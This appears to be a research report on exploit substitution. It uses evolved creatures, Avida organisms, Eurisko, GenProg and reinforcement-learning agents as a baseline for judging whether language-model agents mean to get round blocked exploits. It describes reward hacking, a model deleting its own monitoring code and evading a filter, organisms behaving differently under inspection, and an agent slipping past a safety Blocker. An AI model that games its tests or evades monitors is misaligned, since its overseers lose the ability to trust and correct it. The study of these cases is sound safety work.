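# Replacing a blocked exploit without intent: evolved programs and reinforcement-learning agents as a baseline for judging language-model agents

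## What it means for a blocked exploit to be replaced

Exploit substitution occurs when designers block one exploit in an automatically scored task and further optimization produces another. Peter Krcah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, encountered a simple case while evolving simulated creatures to jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower could no longer score well by standing still. The next experiments produced creatures made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head-first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, scoring nearly ten times better without jumping. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and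 colleagues, 2018) includes this case among 32 anecdotes from people who work with evolving programs.

The same sequence now occurs in language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or editing files. Observers sometimes take it as a sign that the agent was looking for a way to cheat. Krcah's creatures could not have intended to cheat, so cases like his offer a baseline for how often a new exploit replaces a blocked one without intent.

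### Terms

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) use a nearly equivalent two-part test: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on some evaluation function. They note that "reward hacking" sometimes means only exploiting a reward during training and sometimes means exploiting any evaluation, during training or after it. This report uses the wider sense, which makes the term a synonym for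 specification gaming.

Neither definition mentions what the system knows or wants. Krakovna and colleagues say the cause is the designers' description of the task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm.

An exploit is a behavior that earns the score through a flaw in the objective, the tests or the environment. A patch is a change by the designers that makes a known exploit impossible or leaves it unrewarded. Krcah patched the score, but designers can also patch the environment or forbid certain actions. For the stacking task, Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller objective would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily overlook such a condition, and each one they add rules out some behaviors but leaves others open. Developers of language models work in much the same way, and Nishimura-Gasparian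 and colleagues count repeated patching of the environment and the reward among the standard remedies in training.

Exploit substitution is the appearance of a different exploit after a patch has closed the first. If the old behavior continues, the patch has failed and there is no substitution. Krcah's towers and somersaulting poles count as two exploits because the behaviors differ and the patch stopped rewarding only one of them. Both owed their scores to being tall, so one could also say that a single weakness survived the patch. Counting exploits by behavior is useful because an observer can do it from outside the system, but it makes substitution less remarkable than it sounds, since the second exploit may be very similar to the first.

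### Two kinds of search

Evolutionary search imitates animal breeding. The program keeps a population of candidates, each encoded in a data structure called its genome. For creatures like Krcah's, the genome describes a body of connected blocks and a controller that moves the joints. The program copies genomes with small random changes, runs each resulting creature in a simulator and scores it using a rule called the fitness function. Genomes with high scores leave more copies in the next generation, those with low scores tend to disappear, and the cycle repeats. Krcah wanted the creatures to jump, but that goal influenced the search only through the fitness function he wrote, which measured height.

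Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent, which acts repeatedly in an environment and receives a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection that covers more of machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, which is usually a neural network. The agent tries actions, partly at random, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The result is a policy that collects a lot of reward over the long run. If the robot is rewarded for having little visible clutter, a policy that pushes things under the table may collect as much reward as one that tidies up.

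Dharna and colleagues distinguish two ways such training goes wrong. The policy may satisfy the reward as written but not as intended, as with the clutter, or it may break a limit that the developers thought the environment enforced. Both produce exploits in the sense above, and a patch can address either.

In simple cases like these, evolution and reinforcement learning both try variants and keep those that score well, without representing what the designer wanted. Researchers often describe them in language that suggests otherwise. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity", and a few pages later that it "had discovered another cheat" in Krcah's simulator. Readers take the second phrase as shorthand. It is harder to read that way when it describes a language model, because the model has the user's instructions and can often describe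 quite accurately what the user wanted. But developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, especially for mathematics and coding, so some of the models' behavior results from the same kind of trial and selection.

### From getting around a block to intent

The clearest argument linking circumvention to intent comes from work on model forensics, the investigation of why a model did something alarming. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI company catches its model deleting its own monitoring code. The model may have been confused, for instance because it was trying to reduce delays. In that case a cheap safeguard should suffice, such as a regex classifier, which checks commands against text patterns and holds destructive ones until a user approves them. If the model was intentionally subverting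 oversight, the authors expect it to circumvent the classifier, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

The paper uses this point to explain why a company should investigate before it chooses a safeguard. The same point can also be used to test motive, by putting up the filter and watching whether the model gets past it. The reasoning behind this test is quite strong. A confused model does harm because it is mistaken about one particular action. Once the filter blocks that action, the mistake gives the model no reason to try another route to the same harm. A subverting model was using the deletion to achieve some further goal, which it still has after the deletion is blocked, so it has reason to try something else. Circumvention should then be common among subverting models and rare among confused ones, and anyone who observes it should lean toward subversion as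 the explanation.

Treating replacement as a sign of intent is appealing partly because people recognize purpose this way. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* recounts that the psychologist Fritz Heider identified equifinality, the ability to reach a goal by different means, as a cue from which observers perceive intention. The habit appears by nine months of age. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed 16 infants an animated red block that detoured around a wall to reach an object. Another 16 saw the block take the same curved path with no wall there. The experimenters then moved the object, put a new one in its old place, and timed how long the infants looked when the block approached one or the other. Infants who had seen the wall looked longer when the block went to the new object (10.8 seconds on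 average, against 7.4), as though they expected it to keep the same goal. The other group showed no reliable difference. Hernik and Southgate took this to mean that the infants saw a goal because the path made sense given the obstacle, and that repeated approach alone was not enough.

The infants in that experiment attributed a goal to a colored block in a cartoon. Philosophers trying to define goal-directed behavior have also found it hard to avoid including too much. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, identify its main features as persistence, the tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find such a path from many starting points. A student walking to a lecture, a bacterium swimming toward sugar, and a homing torpedo drawn off course by passing whales all have both. A ball rolling around in a bowl also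 keeps returning to the bottom, but few people want to call it goal-directed, so critics complain of "overbreadth" in definitions based on behavior. Lee and McShea set the definition aside and measure degrees of goal directedness. Their measure of persistence corrects for chance, because an entity that wanders at random will sometimes move toward the goal. Switches between exploits need a similar correction before anyone treats them as evidence of purpose.

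An older argument in biology has the same form. Before Darwin, the best available explanation for the fit between organisms and their surroundings was that a designer had intended it. Natural selection gave biologists a way to explain the same fit without a designer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996).

The forensic test faces a similar challenge. If systems without intent also switch exploits when designers block one, a switch alone cannot show intent. The test compares a confused model with a subverting one, but plain search is neither. It has no mistaken belief and no plan against the designers, yet it can still arrive at a second exploit because that exploit also scores well. A confused model might also switch. If it was trying to reduce delays and thought the monitoring code was unnecessary, a filter that blocked the deletion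 would leave the delays in place, and the model might well try to disable the code another way for the same innocent reason.

Despite this challenge, a switch can still be useful evidence, depending on how often each kind of system switches. The forensic researchers already take the challenge into account. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviors for which investigators found benign explanations, and warns that many motives fit the same behavior. *Why did my model do that*, an earlier post on the problem, points out that an agent caught planting a bug in its own monitoring code could still be confused or mistaken, even though the evidence seems conclusive. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the premise that behavior alone does not establish misalignment.

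### Three questions inside "intent"

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "intentional." *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* describes research in which psychologists asked people what makes an action intentional and found five components in their answers: a desire for an outcome, beliefs about an action that leads to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to perform it, and awareness of what one is doing. Someone who says that an agent "meant to" get around a patch may have any of these in mind, so it helps to ask three narrower questions about exploit substitution.

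One question is whether anything searched for the replacement, since an agent can switch exploits without searching after the patch. It may have used both all along, with the patch removing only the one it used more often, or it may have found the second by luck. In Krcah's experiments the evolutionary program plainly did search, because it generated and scored one creature after another.

Whether the training process or the agent did the searching is a separate question. Krcah's somersaulting creature kicked and fell because its genome made it do so. The breeding program, not the creature, had compared alternatives over many generations. A language model can be in a similar position. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that handled particular test cases instead of solving the problem because training had rewarded that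 behavior, which then continued in later use. But a language-model agent might also weigh several options within a single attempt and choose one because it gets around the task, which would make it a sought exploit.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have some evidence on whether exploits come from reasoning or from trained habit, although not from patched exploits. They argued that more reasoning should produce more exploits if the exploits come from the reasoning, but should give models a chance to reconsider if they exploit by something like instinct. All six models they compared exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low. However, the error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploits. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with reasoning switched off. The results slightly favor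 reasoned exploits, but trained habits remain a plausible explanation.

The remaining question is whether the agent knew that the result was unwanted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes this its main distinction. It classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic similarly asks whether a model that complies with a harmful request failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and proceeded. Searching for a workaround doesn't imply knowing that it is unwanted, because an agent can search deliberately while believing that the user would welcome one, as a contractor might when the specified part is out of stock. An agent can also repeat a trained habit without searching, while being able to say that the user would object.

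The answer is no for a jumping creature, but it may not be a clear yes or no for a language model, since one part of the network could drive a behavior while another represents a negative judgment of it. The post raises this possibility and, in response, treats a motive as any simple, easily described factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. By that definition, a single switch of exploits isn't enough to establish a motive, because it shows the model's behavior in only one situation.

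## Evolved programs and creatures that found a second loophole

Krcah's story is on record because Lehman and colleagues asked for such anecdotes on digital-evolution mailing lists for their 2018 collection. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions and made the contributors co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Until then, researchers had mainly told these stories to each other in their labs and at conferences. Papers rarely include them, because a paper normally reports only the final successful experiments. By that stage, the researchers have repaired the simulator or rewritten the fitness function to stop the exploits.

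In three of the 32 anecdotes, a different exploit appeared after the first was patched. A fourth case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, is older and comes from Lenat's own papers.

### Krcah's jumping creatures

Lehman and colleagues trace the jumping creatures to *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008), which proposes an algorithm for evolving a robot's body together with the neural network that controls it. The first experiments usually produced the creatures Krčah wanted, which stood around 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters off the ground. They only occasionally produced motionless towers.

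After Krcah changed the fitness score, the results looked like a great success. He discovered the somersaults only when he watched the creatures move, because the scores didn't distinguish a somersault from a very good jump.

The poles probably did not descend from the towers, because Krcah ran a new set of experiments with the new score, and each set seems to have started afresh. The same kind of search produced a different exploit under each score, but no creature, and perhaps no population, switched from one exploit to the other. Lehman and colleagues do not report whether Krcah found a third measure that worked.

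### Ofria's self-copying programs

Charles Ofria's case involves Avida, a platform in which each digital organism is a short program that can copy itself, with occasional mutations. There is no fitness function, and organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Avida also rewards organisms that perform computational tasks by running their code faster, which speeds up their replication.

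Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Lehman and colleagues connect this research with a 2001 paper in *Nature* by Wilke, Wang, Ofria and others. The advantage that organisms gained from the tasks interfered with the study, so Ofria tried to stop any mutation from speeding up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, which should have stopped replication rates from improving.

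Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria realized that the test environment gave every organism the same inputs. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement and they passed. In the normal environment, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than before. Lehman and colleagues describe this as "playing dead".

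His first patch was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution used in the normal environment, so organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rewarding tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of skipping it during the test and surviving. It could then perform the task in the normal environment and replicate faster. Performing the task at random was better than always performing it, which meant failing the test, or never performing it, which brought no reward.

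The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. The first patch had made the test more realistic but still judged each mutant on a single trial, whereas an organism could not escape the lineage check by being lucky once.

Both exploits resemble how someone would behave if they knew about an inspection. But the organisms were short programs that varied at random, and Ofria's test deleted the ones that replicated quickly during measurement.

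Tom Ray's Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs, had a similar back-and-forth, but the experimenter imposed none of the blocks. Some organisms lacked the code for copying a genome and ran a neighbor's copying code instead. This made them shorter, so they took less computation to copy. Other organisms evolved immunity to these parasites. The parasites located a neighbor's code through matching patterns called templates, so an organism whose templates no longer matched could escape. Parasites then evolved that got around the immunity. No designer objected to the parasites, so they were not exploits in the sense that Krcah's towers were, but evolution both blocked a route and produced its replacement.

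### Punch's carbon structures

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. Punch's team used the energy calculated with this model as the fitness function, with lower energy counting as better.

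The search returned arrangements with very low energy in which all the atoms occupied the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed this. The physicists patched the model so that atoms could not coincide, and the team ran the search again. The new low-energy arrangements broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

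This account is the shortest and the hardest to check, because Lehman and colleagues cite no publication for it and do not name the second law. It still shows that a model can be sound for its intended uses and have several unrelated faults elsewhere. The physicists had presumably tested their model on realistic arrangements of atoms, but the search could also try unrealistic ones.

### Eurisko and the wargame

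Lenat developed the program Eurisko at Stanford University to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb). One of the subjects he gave it was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame with a national tournament. Each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules about costs, weapons, armor and fuel. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the battles depend mostly on the fleets' designs and little on tactics.

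Lenat manually entered 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the number of ships, their size and their weapons, discarded designs that broke the game's rules, and ran simulated battles lasting between 2 and 30 minutes each. After a battle, it compared the two fleets, proposed general design rules that would favor the winner, and tested them against earlier battles. It made alterations at random at first, then used the design rules that had survived testing to narrow them down.

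Lenat's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships. Most were slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the opponent sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange and lost 5, a loss it could not sustain. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed and extremely agile ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a "lifeboat" was the sole survivor of a poor fleet and the other side could not finish it off. Before the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, Lenat could leave only this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and start the battle again, as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

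Another tactic involved fuel tenders, the ships that carry fuel for the rest of the fleet. The rules required players to hold back a minimum share of their tonnage as tenders. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) reports that one of Eurisko's heuristics, which considers what happens when one thing fills two roles, led it to use warships as tenders. When a ship at the front suffered moderate damage, it swapped places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules allowed this, but players had previously done it only in desperation.

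For 1982, the tournament directors banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and made it slower for ships to change places. Lenat writes that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. Like changing places, this got damaged ships out of the line. Lenat entered a new fleet of very fast ships with no armor and won again. The directors planned more changes for 1983.

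The directors wanted a plausible space battle and patched the rules to get one, so from their point of view this is a clear case of exploit substitution. Lenat, however, says that the goal was to win the tournament, and that the rules' lack of realism promised to help. He was hoping for loopholes and entered the resulting fleet, whereas Krcah and Punch were trying to prevent the behavior they got.

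He also steered the search. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. The whole project used 1,300 hours of processor time. Lenat divides the credit for the win "60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, and adds that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, and he recognized the rest. One of those he had to recognize was a fighter that could carry itself into battle without a carrier, which Eurisko produced more or less accidentally and did not rate highly. Where Lenat describes the self-sinking ship, he does not say who thought of it.

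Later accounts tend to give the program more credit. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes a fleet designed on principles that Eurisko discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor", which understates Lenat's 60 percent share. The division of labor is also hard to establish independently. A forum poster complained in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* that Lenat had never released the source code and that how he won remained something of a mystery.

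Unlike the evolutionary cases, Eurisko also carried general lessons from one set of rules to the next. One of its heuristics was that the best decision in designing a fleet is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Many of the 1981 designs were illegal or useless in 1982, but Lenat says that most of the general heuristics remained valid. Eurisko used the near-extreme heuristic to design a ship with almost no defense, which led the opponent in the 1982 final to resign. As far as anyone reports, Krcah's second set of experiments inherited nothing like this from the first. Eurisko therefore falls between plain search and a system that has learned where loopholes are likely to be. It is also the weakest of the four cases as evidence of what happens without intent, because Lenat chose which heuristics survived.

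### GenProg's unrelated exploits

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, has produced several well-known exploits that can look like a chain. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the fault. GenProg makes variants of the program by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in it, or swapping two statements. It concentrates these changes on code that runs during a failing test. Variants that pass more tests have more offspring, and the search stops when one passes them all. The tests are the only information GenProg has about what the program should do.

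Lehman and colleagues describe three exploits:

- MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.
- In other experiments the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One variant deleted the files when it ran, and the test then gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers.
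- In another project the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

These exploits occurred in separate projects with different tests, and none was a response to a patch that closed another. They show variety, since one program-repair method found weaknesses in a check on the output, in the storage of the correct answers and in a limit on resources. The variant that deleted the file may not have benefited, because its competitors received the same perfect score.

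Lehman and colleagues say that in all these cases the researchers "eventually" got working programs by updating the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior. "Eventually" suggests that a single patch was not always enough, but they give no details of further exploits.

Le Goues and colleagues give an example of a successful patch to the tests. A web server crashes when a request gives a negative length for its contents. If the only test is whether the server is still running afterward, a variant that ignores every request will pass. The programmer can rule this out by adding a test that requests an ordinary page and compares the result with the expected page. GenProg eventually copies a length check from another part of the server, and that version passes both tests. The do-nothing variant is part of a worked example, so it doesn't count as a documented exploit.

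In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on the project, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that tests specify only part of what a program should do, so a program can pass them all and still fail in some other way. They describe a repair that removed a security hole from PHP, a language used for websites, but also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When they ran past requests to a website through the repaired version, the proportion of PHP requests with a different result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to call such a repair an exploit depends on whether anyone needs the missing function, and in this case hardly anyone did.

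### Patches that held

In other stories from the 2018 collection, one round of patching appears to have been enough. The earliest involve Karl Sims, whose virtual creatures of 1994 inspired Krcah's. Sims wanted his creatures to move across land and scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Some evolved to be tall and rigid and just fell over, and a few of these somersaulted to keep going. Sims then gave each creature time to fall before scoring began. Krcah met a similar trick years later, and the same fix might have worked for him, although a creature that could kick might also have evolved to wait until scoring began.

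Sims had trouble with swimming and jumping too. His simulator calculated movement in steps, using a simple method that accumulated errors when something moved very fast. Swimming creatures evolved that twitched small body parts and used the errors to travel at impossible speeds. Jumping creatures exploited a fault in how the simulator handled collisions, which threw them into the air if they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

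The video game NERO, released in 2005, let players train robots that evolved during play. Players could put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around obstacles. During development, robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upward, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the surface. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the calculation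 of the time step. Making all three changes at once may have prevented a second exploit from appearing.

In the last case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune presented simulated agents with food and poison, and changed which objects were edible each generation so that each agent would have to learn for itself. Some neural networks evolved to succeed while ignoring almost all their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by reversing whatever had last earned it a reward. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

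The table sets these patches beside the ones that led to another exploit.

| Case | Objective | Exploit | Patch | Next exploit | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's jumpers | Jump high | Motionless towers | Score the height of the lowest block | Somersaulting poles | Not reported |
| Ofria's organisms | Keep replication rates from improving | Stop replicating on the test's fixed inputs | Random test inputs | Perform tasks only some of the time | Lineage check worked |
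| Punch's carbon | Find realistic low-energy structures | All atoms at one point | Forbid atoms to coincide | Violation of another physical law | Physicists left |
| Eurisko's fleets | Win battles under the tournament rules | Warships in reserve replace damaged ships | Slower changes of place | Damaged ship sinks itself | Won in 1981 and 1982; more rule changes followed |
| Sims's walkers | Move quickly over land | Tall bodies that fall over | Let bodies fall before scoring | None reported | Patch held |
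| Sims's swimmers | Swim | Twitching that exploits calculation errors | Simulator fix | None reported | Realistic movement |
| Sims's jumpers | Jump | Self-collisions that launch the body | Simulator fix | None reported | Realistic movement |
| NERO robots | Go around walls | Wiggle up the walls | Game-engine bug fix | None reported | Robots went around |
| Cheney's soft robots | Move across the ground | Vibrate by sinking into the ground | More damping, larger bodies, adjusted time step | None reported | More realistic movement |
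| Ellefsen's learners | Learn which objects are edible | Alternate between eating and not eating | Random order | None reported | Patch held |

Three patches in the table led to a new exploit, and none is reported for another six. These counts exclude Eurisko, which is not in the collection, and GenProg, whose later rounds nobody describes. One in three can't be used as a baseline rate because Lehman and colleagues chose stories for being surprising, which favors exploits that came back in a new form over those that were fixed quickly. Nobody counted the patches that simply worked. There is also a bias in the other direction, because published papers leave out failed rounds and short anecdotes may do the same, so "None reported" in the table does not establish that no new exploit appeared.

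Other stories in the collection leave out what happened when the researchers tried to exclude unwanted results, so they are not evidence for or against substitution. In one, an evolved lens system outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. In another, Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues evolved maps of underground rock that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as piles of rock that nobody with experience would accept.

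Based on experience, Lehman and colleagues advise people who use evolutionary search to expect it to reveal faults in the fitness function "iteratively", and they say that several rounds of refinement are often necessary. They also propose a survey of how often researchers meet surprising results. A similar survey about patches would be more useful here, and it would have to include patches that no new exploit followed. Three clear examples in quite different settings, from Krcah, Ofria and Punch, establish that evolutionary search can replace a blocked exploit when neither the search nor the creatures could have intended it.

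### Working around a disabled part

In some related stories, systems lost the use of a part and evolved a way to manage without it. The part was a legitimate means of doing the task, so there was no exploit to replace. But these systems also found an unexpected method after another was blocked, and an observer who judged only by the new method might see the same determination in it.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen saw this pattern in 1996 without intending to block anything. They were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution still succeeded but took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that its main motor no longer worked, so it could not turn directly toward distant targets. The evolved networks instead swung the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole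 robot a little. They repeated this movement until the arm reached the target. These networks had evolved with the dead motor and had never had a working one to lose, so they were not persisting after an injury, although their behavior looks like it.

Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage in less than two minutes. They prepared it by evolving a large collection of gaits in simulation with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best candidate of each of many kinds instead of a single winner. The kinds differed in how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One kind required that no foot touch the ground at all, which the team assumed was impossible. The search found a gait of this kind in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the starting position of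 the feet didn't matter.

The elbow-walker broke no rule and met its specification, so Lehman and colleagues class it as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. They put the next case among the exploits of bugs and faulty simulations, although the two cases are not very different.

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. Instead, the search found movements that restored the grip. The arm pushed the box toward its base, brought the gripper close and swept it quickly across the table, so that the collision with the box forced the fingers apart. The fingers then held the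 box firmly enough for the arm to carry it to a wide range of positions.

The gripper case is the closest of these to the forensic test in which a company blocks a model's action and watches whether the model reaches the same result another way. The researchers disabled a specific ability, and the search found a way to produce the same effect that they had not considered. By that test's standard, the arm circumvented the block, although MAP-Elites had only varied movements and kept those that put the box somewhere new or put it in an earlier position better than before.

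## Reinforcement-learning agents that found a second loophole

Unlike Krcah's creatures, a reinforcement-learning agent can itself switch from one exploit to another, because it can keep training after designers block the first. A case counts as evidence only if there is a record of both the patch and what the agent did next, and many famous exploits lack one. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score circled in a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues retell this story among their 26 anecdotes but mention no attempt to fix the scoring and retrain the agent.

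Two exploits in the dungeon game NetHack came from different teams using different rewards, and no patch to the first led to the second. In a 2021 competition, many agents trained on the game's score stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of making progress. Martin Klissarov and colleagues later trained agents to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Their agents succeeded 40 percent of the time, an unprecedented rate, but did so on the first level. They ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance, and the success check accepted a monster that happened to look like the Oracle.

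### Road Runner and the Blocker

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and scores points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Agents trained to maximize the score often learn to get themselves killed. An agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 repeats part of that level and earns more there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers call this the Score Exploit and say the agent kills itself intentionally, which is again shorthand.

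In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to prevent every death on Level 1. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the game at reduced speed. When the agent was about to touch the coyote, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then used about 20,000 frames from this period to train a second neural network, the Blocker, to recognize the actions the person had blocked. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

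At first the agent rarely died, but after 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still preventing the usual Score Exploit, but the agent had found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until the coyote killed it. This part of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. An even earlier version of the Blocker had also failed to prevent some deaths, which happened in different ways.

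The researchers then looked through the Blocker's training data, spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled examples, and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame with the faulty Blocker to 0.0001. The rate with no oversight was 0.005, so the improved Blocker prevented about 98 percent of deaths. Saunders and colleagues do not say whether the remaining deaths earned the agent extra points.

They describe the agent as randomly searching for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent's network received only a small grayscale image of the screen, which did not show that a Blocker existed. Random exploration occasionally led to a death that the Blocker missed. The agent then collected the extra points without a penalty, and training made the same actions more likely.

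The Blocker had the same role as the filter in the forensic test for language models, and the Road Runner agent got past it without planning to. The agent needed millions more frames of training to do this, whereas a model in the forensic test may get around the filter in its next few actions.

The Blocker also left the agent's incentive in place. The agent still scored more by repeating Level 1 than by moving on to Level 2, so any death the Blocker missed was worth as much as the original exploit. Counting by behavior gives two exploits, but both took advantage of the same fault in the score.

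Saunders and colleagues had more success with two other games. In Pong, they declared a zone near the bottom of the screen off-limits to the agent's paddle. The Blocker kept the paddle out in every case, even with an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. In Space Invaders, it prevented the agent from ever shooting its own defensive barriers.

Even so, the Pong agent continued to try to enter the zone about once in every hundred games, although doing so earned nothing and brought a penalty. To find out why, the researchers switched off further learning and made the agent always take the action it rated highest. The attempts stopped. When the agent chose actions this way but kept learning, the rate rose to about 8 in every hundred games. The researchers concluded that as the network trained on other situations, it partly forgot to avoid the zone and had to try the forbidden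 action again. In an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Someone who saw only the repeated attempts might well mistake them for determination.

### StarCraft battles

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The designers wanted the agents to coordinate their attacks and defeat the enemy quickly. To guide training, they rewarded the agents for every point of health or shield an enemy unit lost.

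*Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) pits two teams of learning agents against each other in StarCraft battles. It explains that units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that recover if nobody attacks the unit for a while. One Protoss unit, the stalker, has 80 health points and 80 shield points. Agents that destroy a stalker outright do 160 points of damage and earn any bonus for the kill. If they strip the shield, wait for it to recover and strip it again, they can do up to 80 points of damage each time for as long as the battle lasts.

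Mikayel Samvelyan, first author of the paper that introduced SMAC, described this exploit firsthand to Dharna and colleagues. The agents could have eliminated Protoss units but repeatedly let their shields recover and attacked them again. Samvelyan points out that this maximized the reward but was a poor way to play.

Dharna and colleagues write that after a patch for the shield exploit, the agents "managed to break the simulator itself." According to Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same experiments, the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. Control then passed to StarCraft II's built-in program, a fairly good player, which fought the battle for them. Foerster says that rewards were going up and the team thought the agents were learning to win battles, until the researchers looked at the behavior. Samvelyan and colleagues changed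 how the environment handled its boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in, and nobody reports a third exploit.

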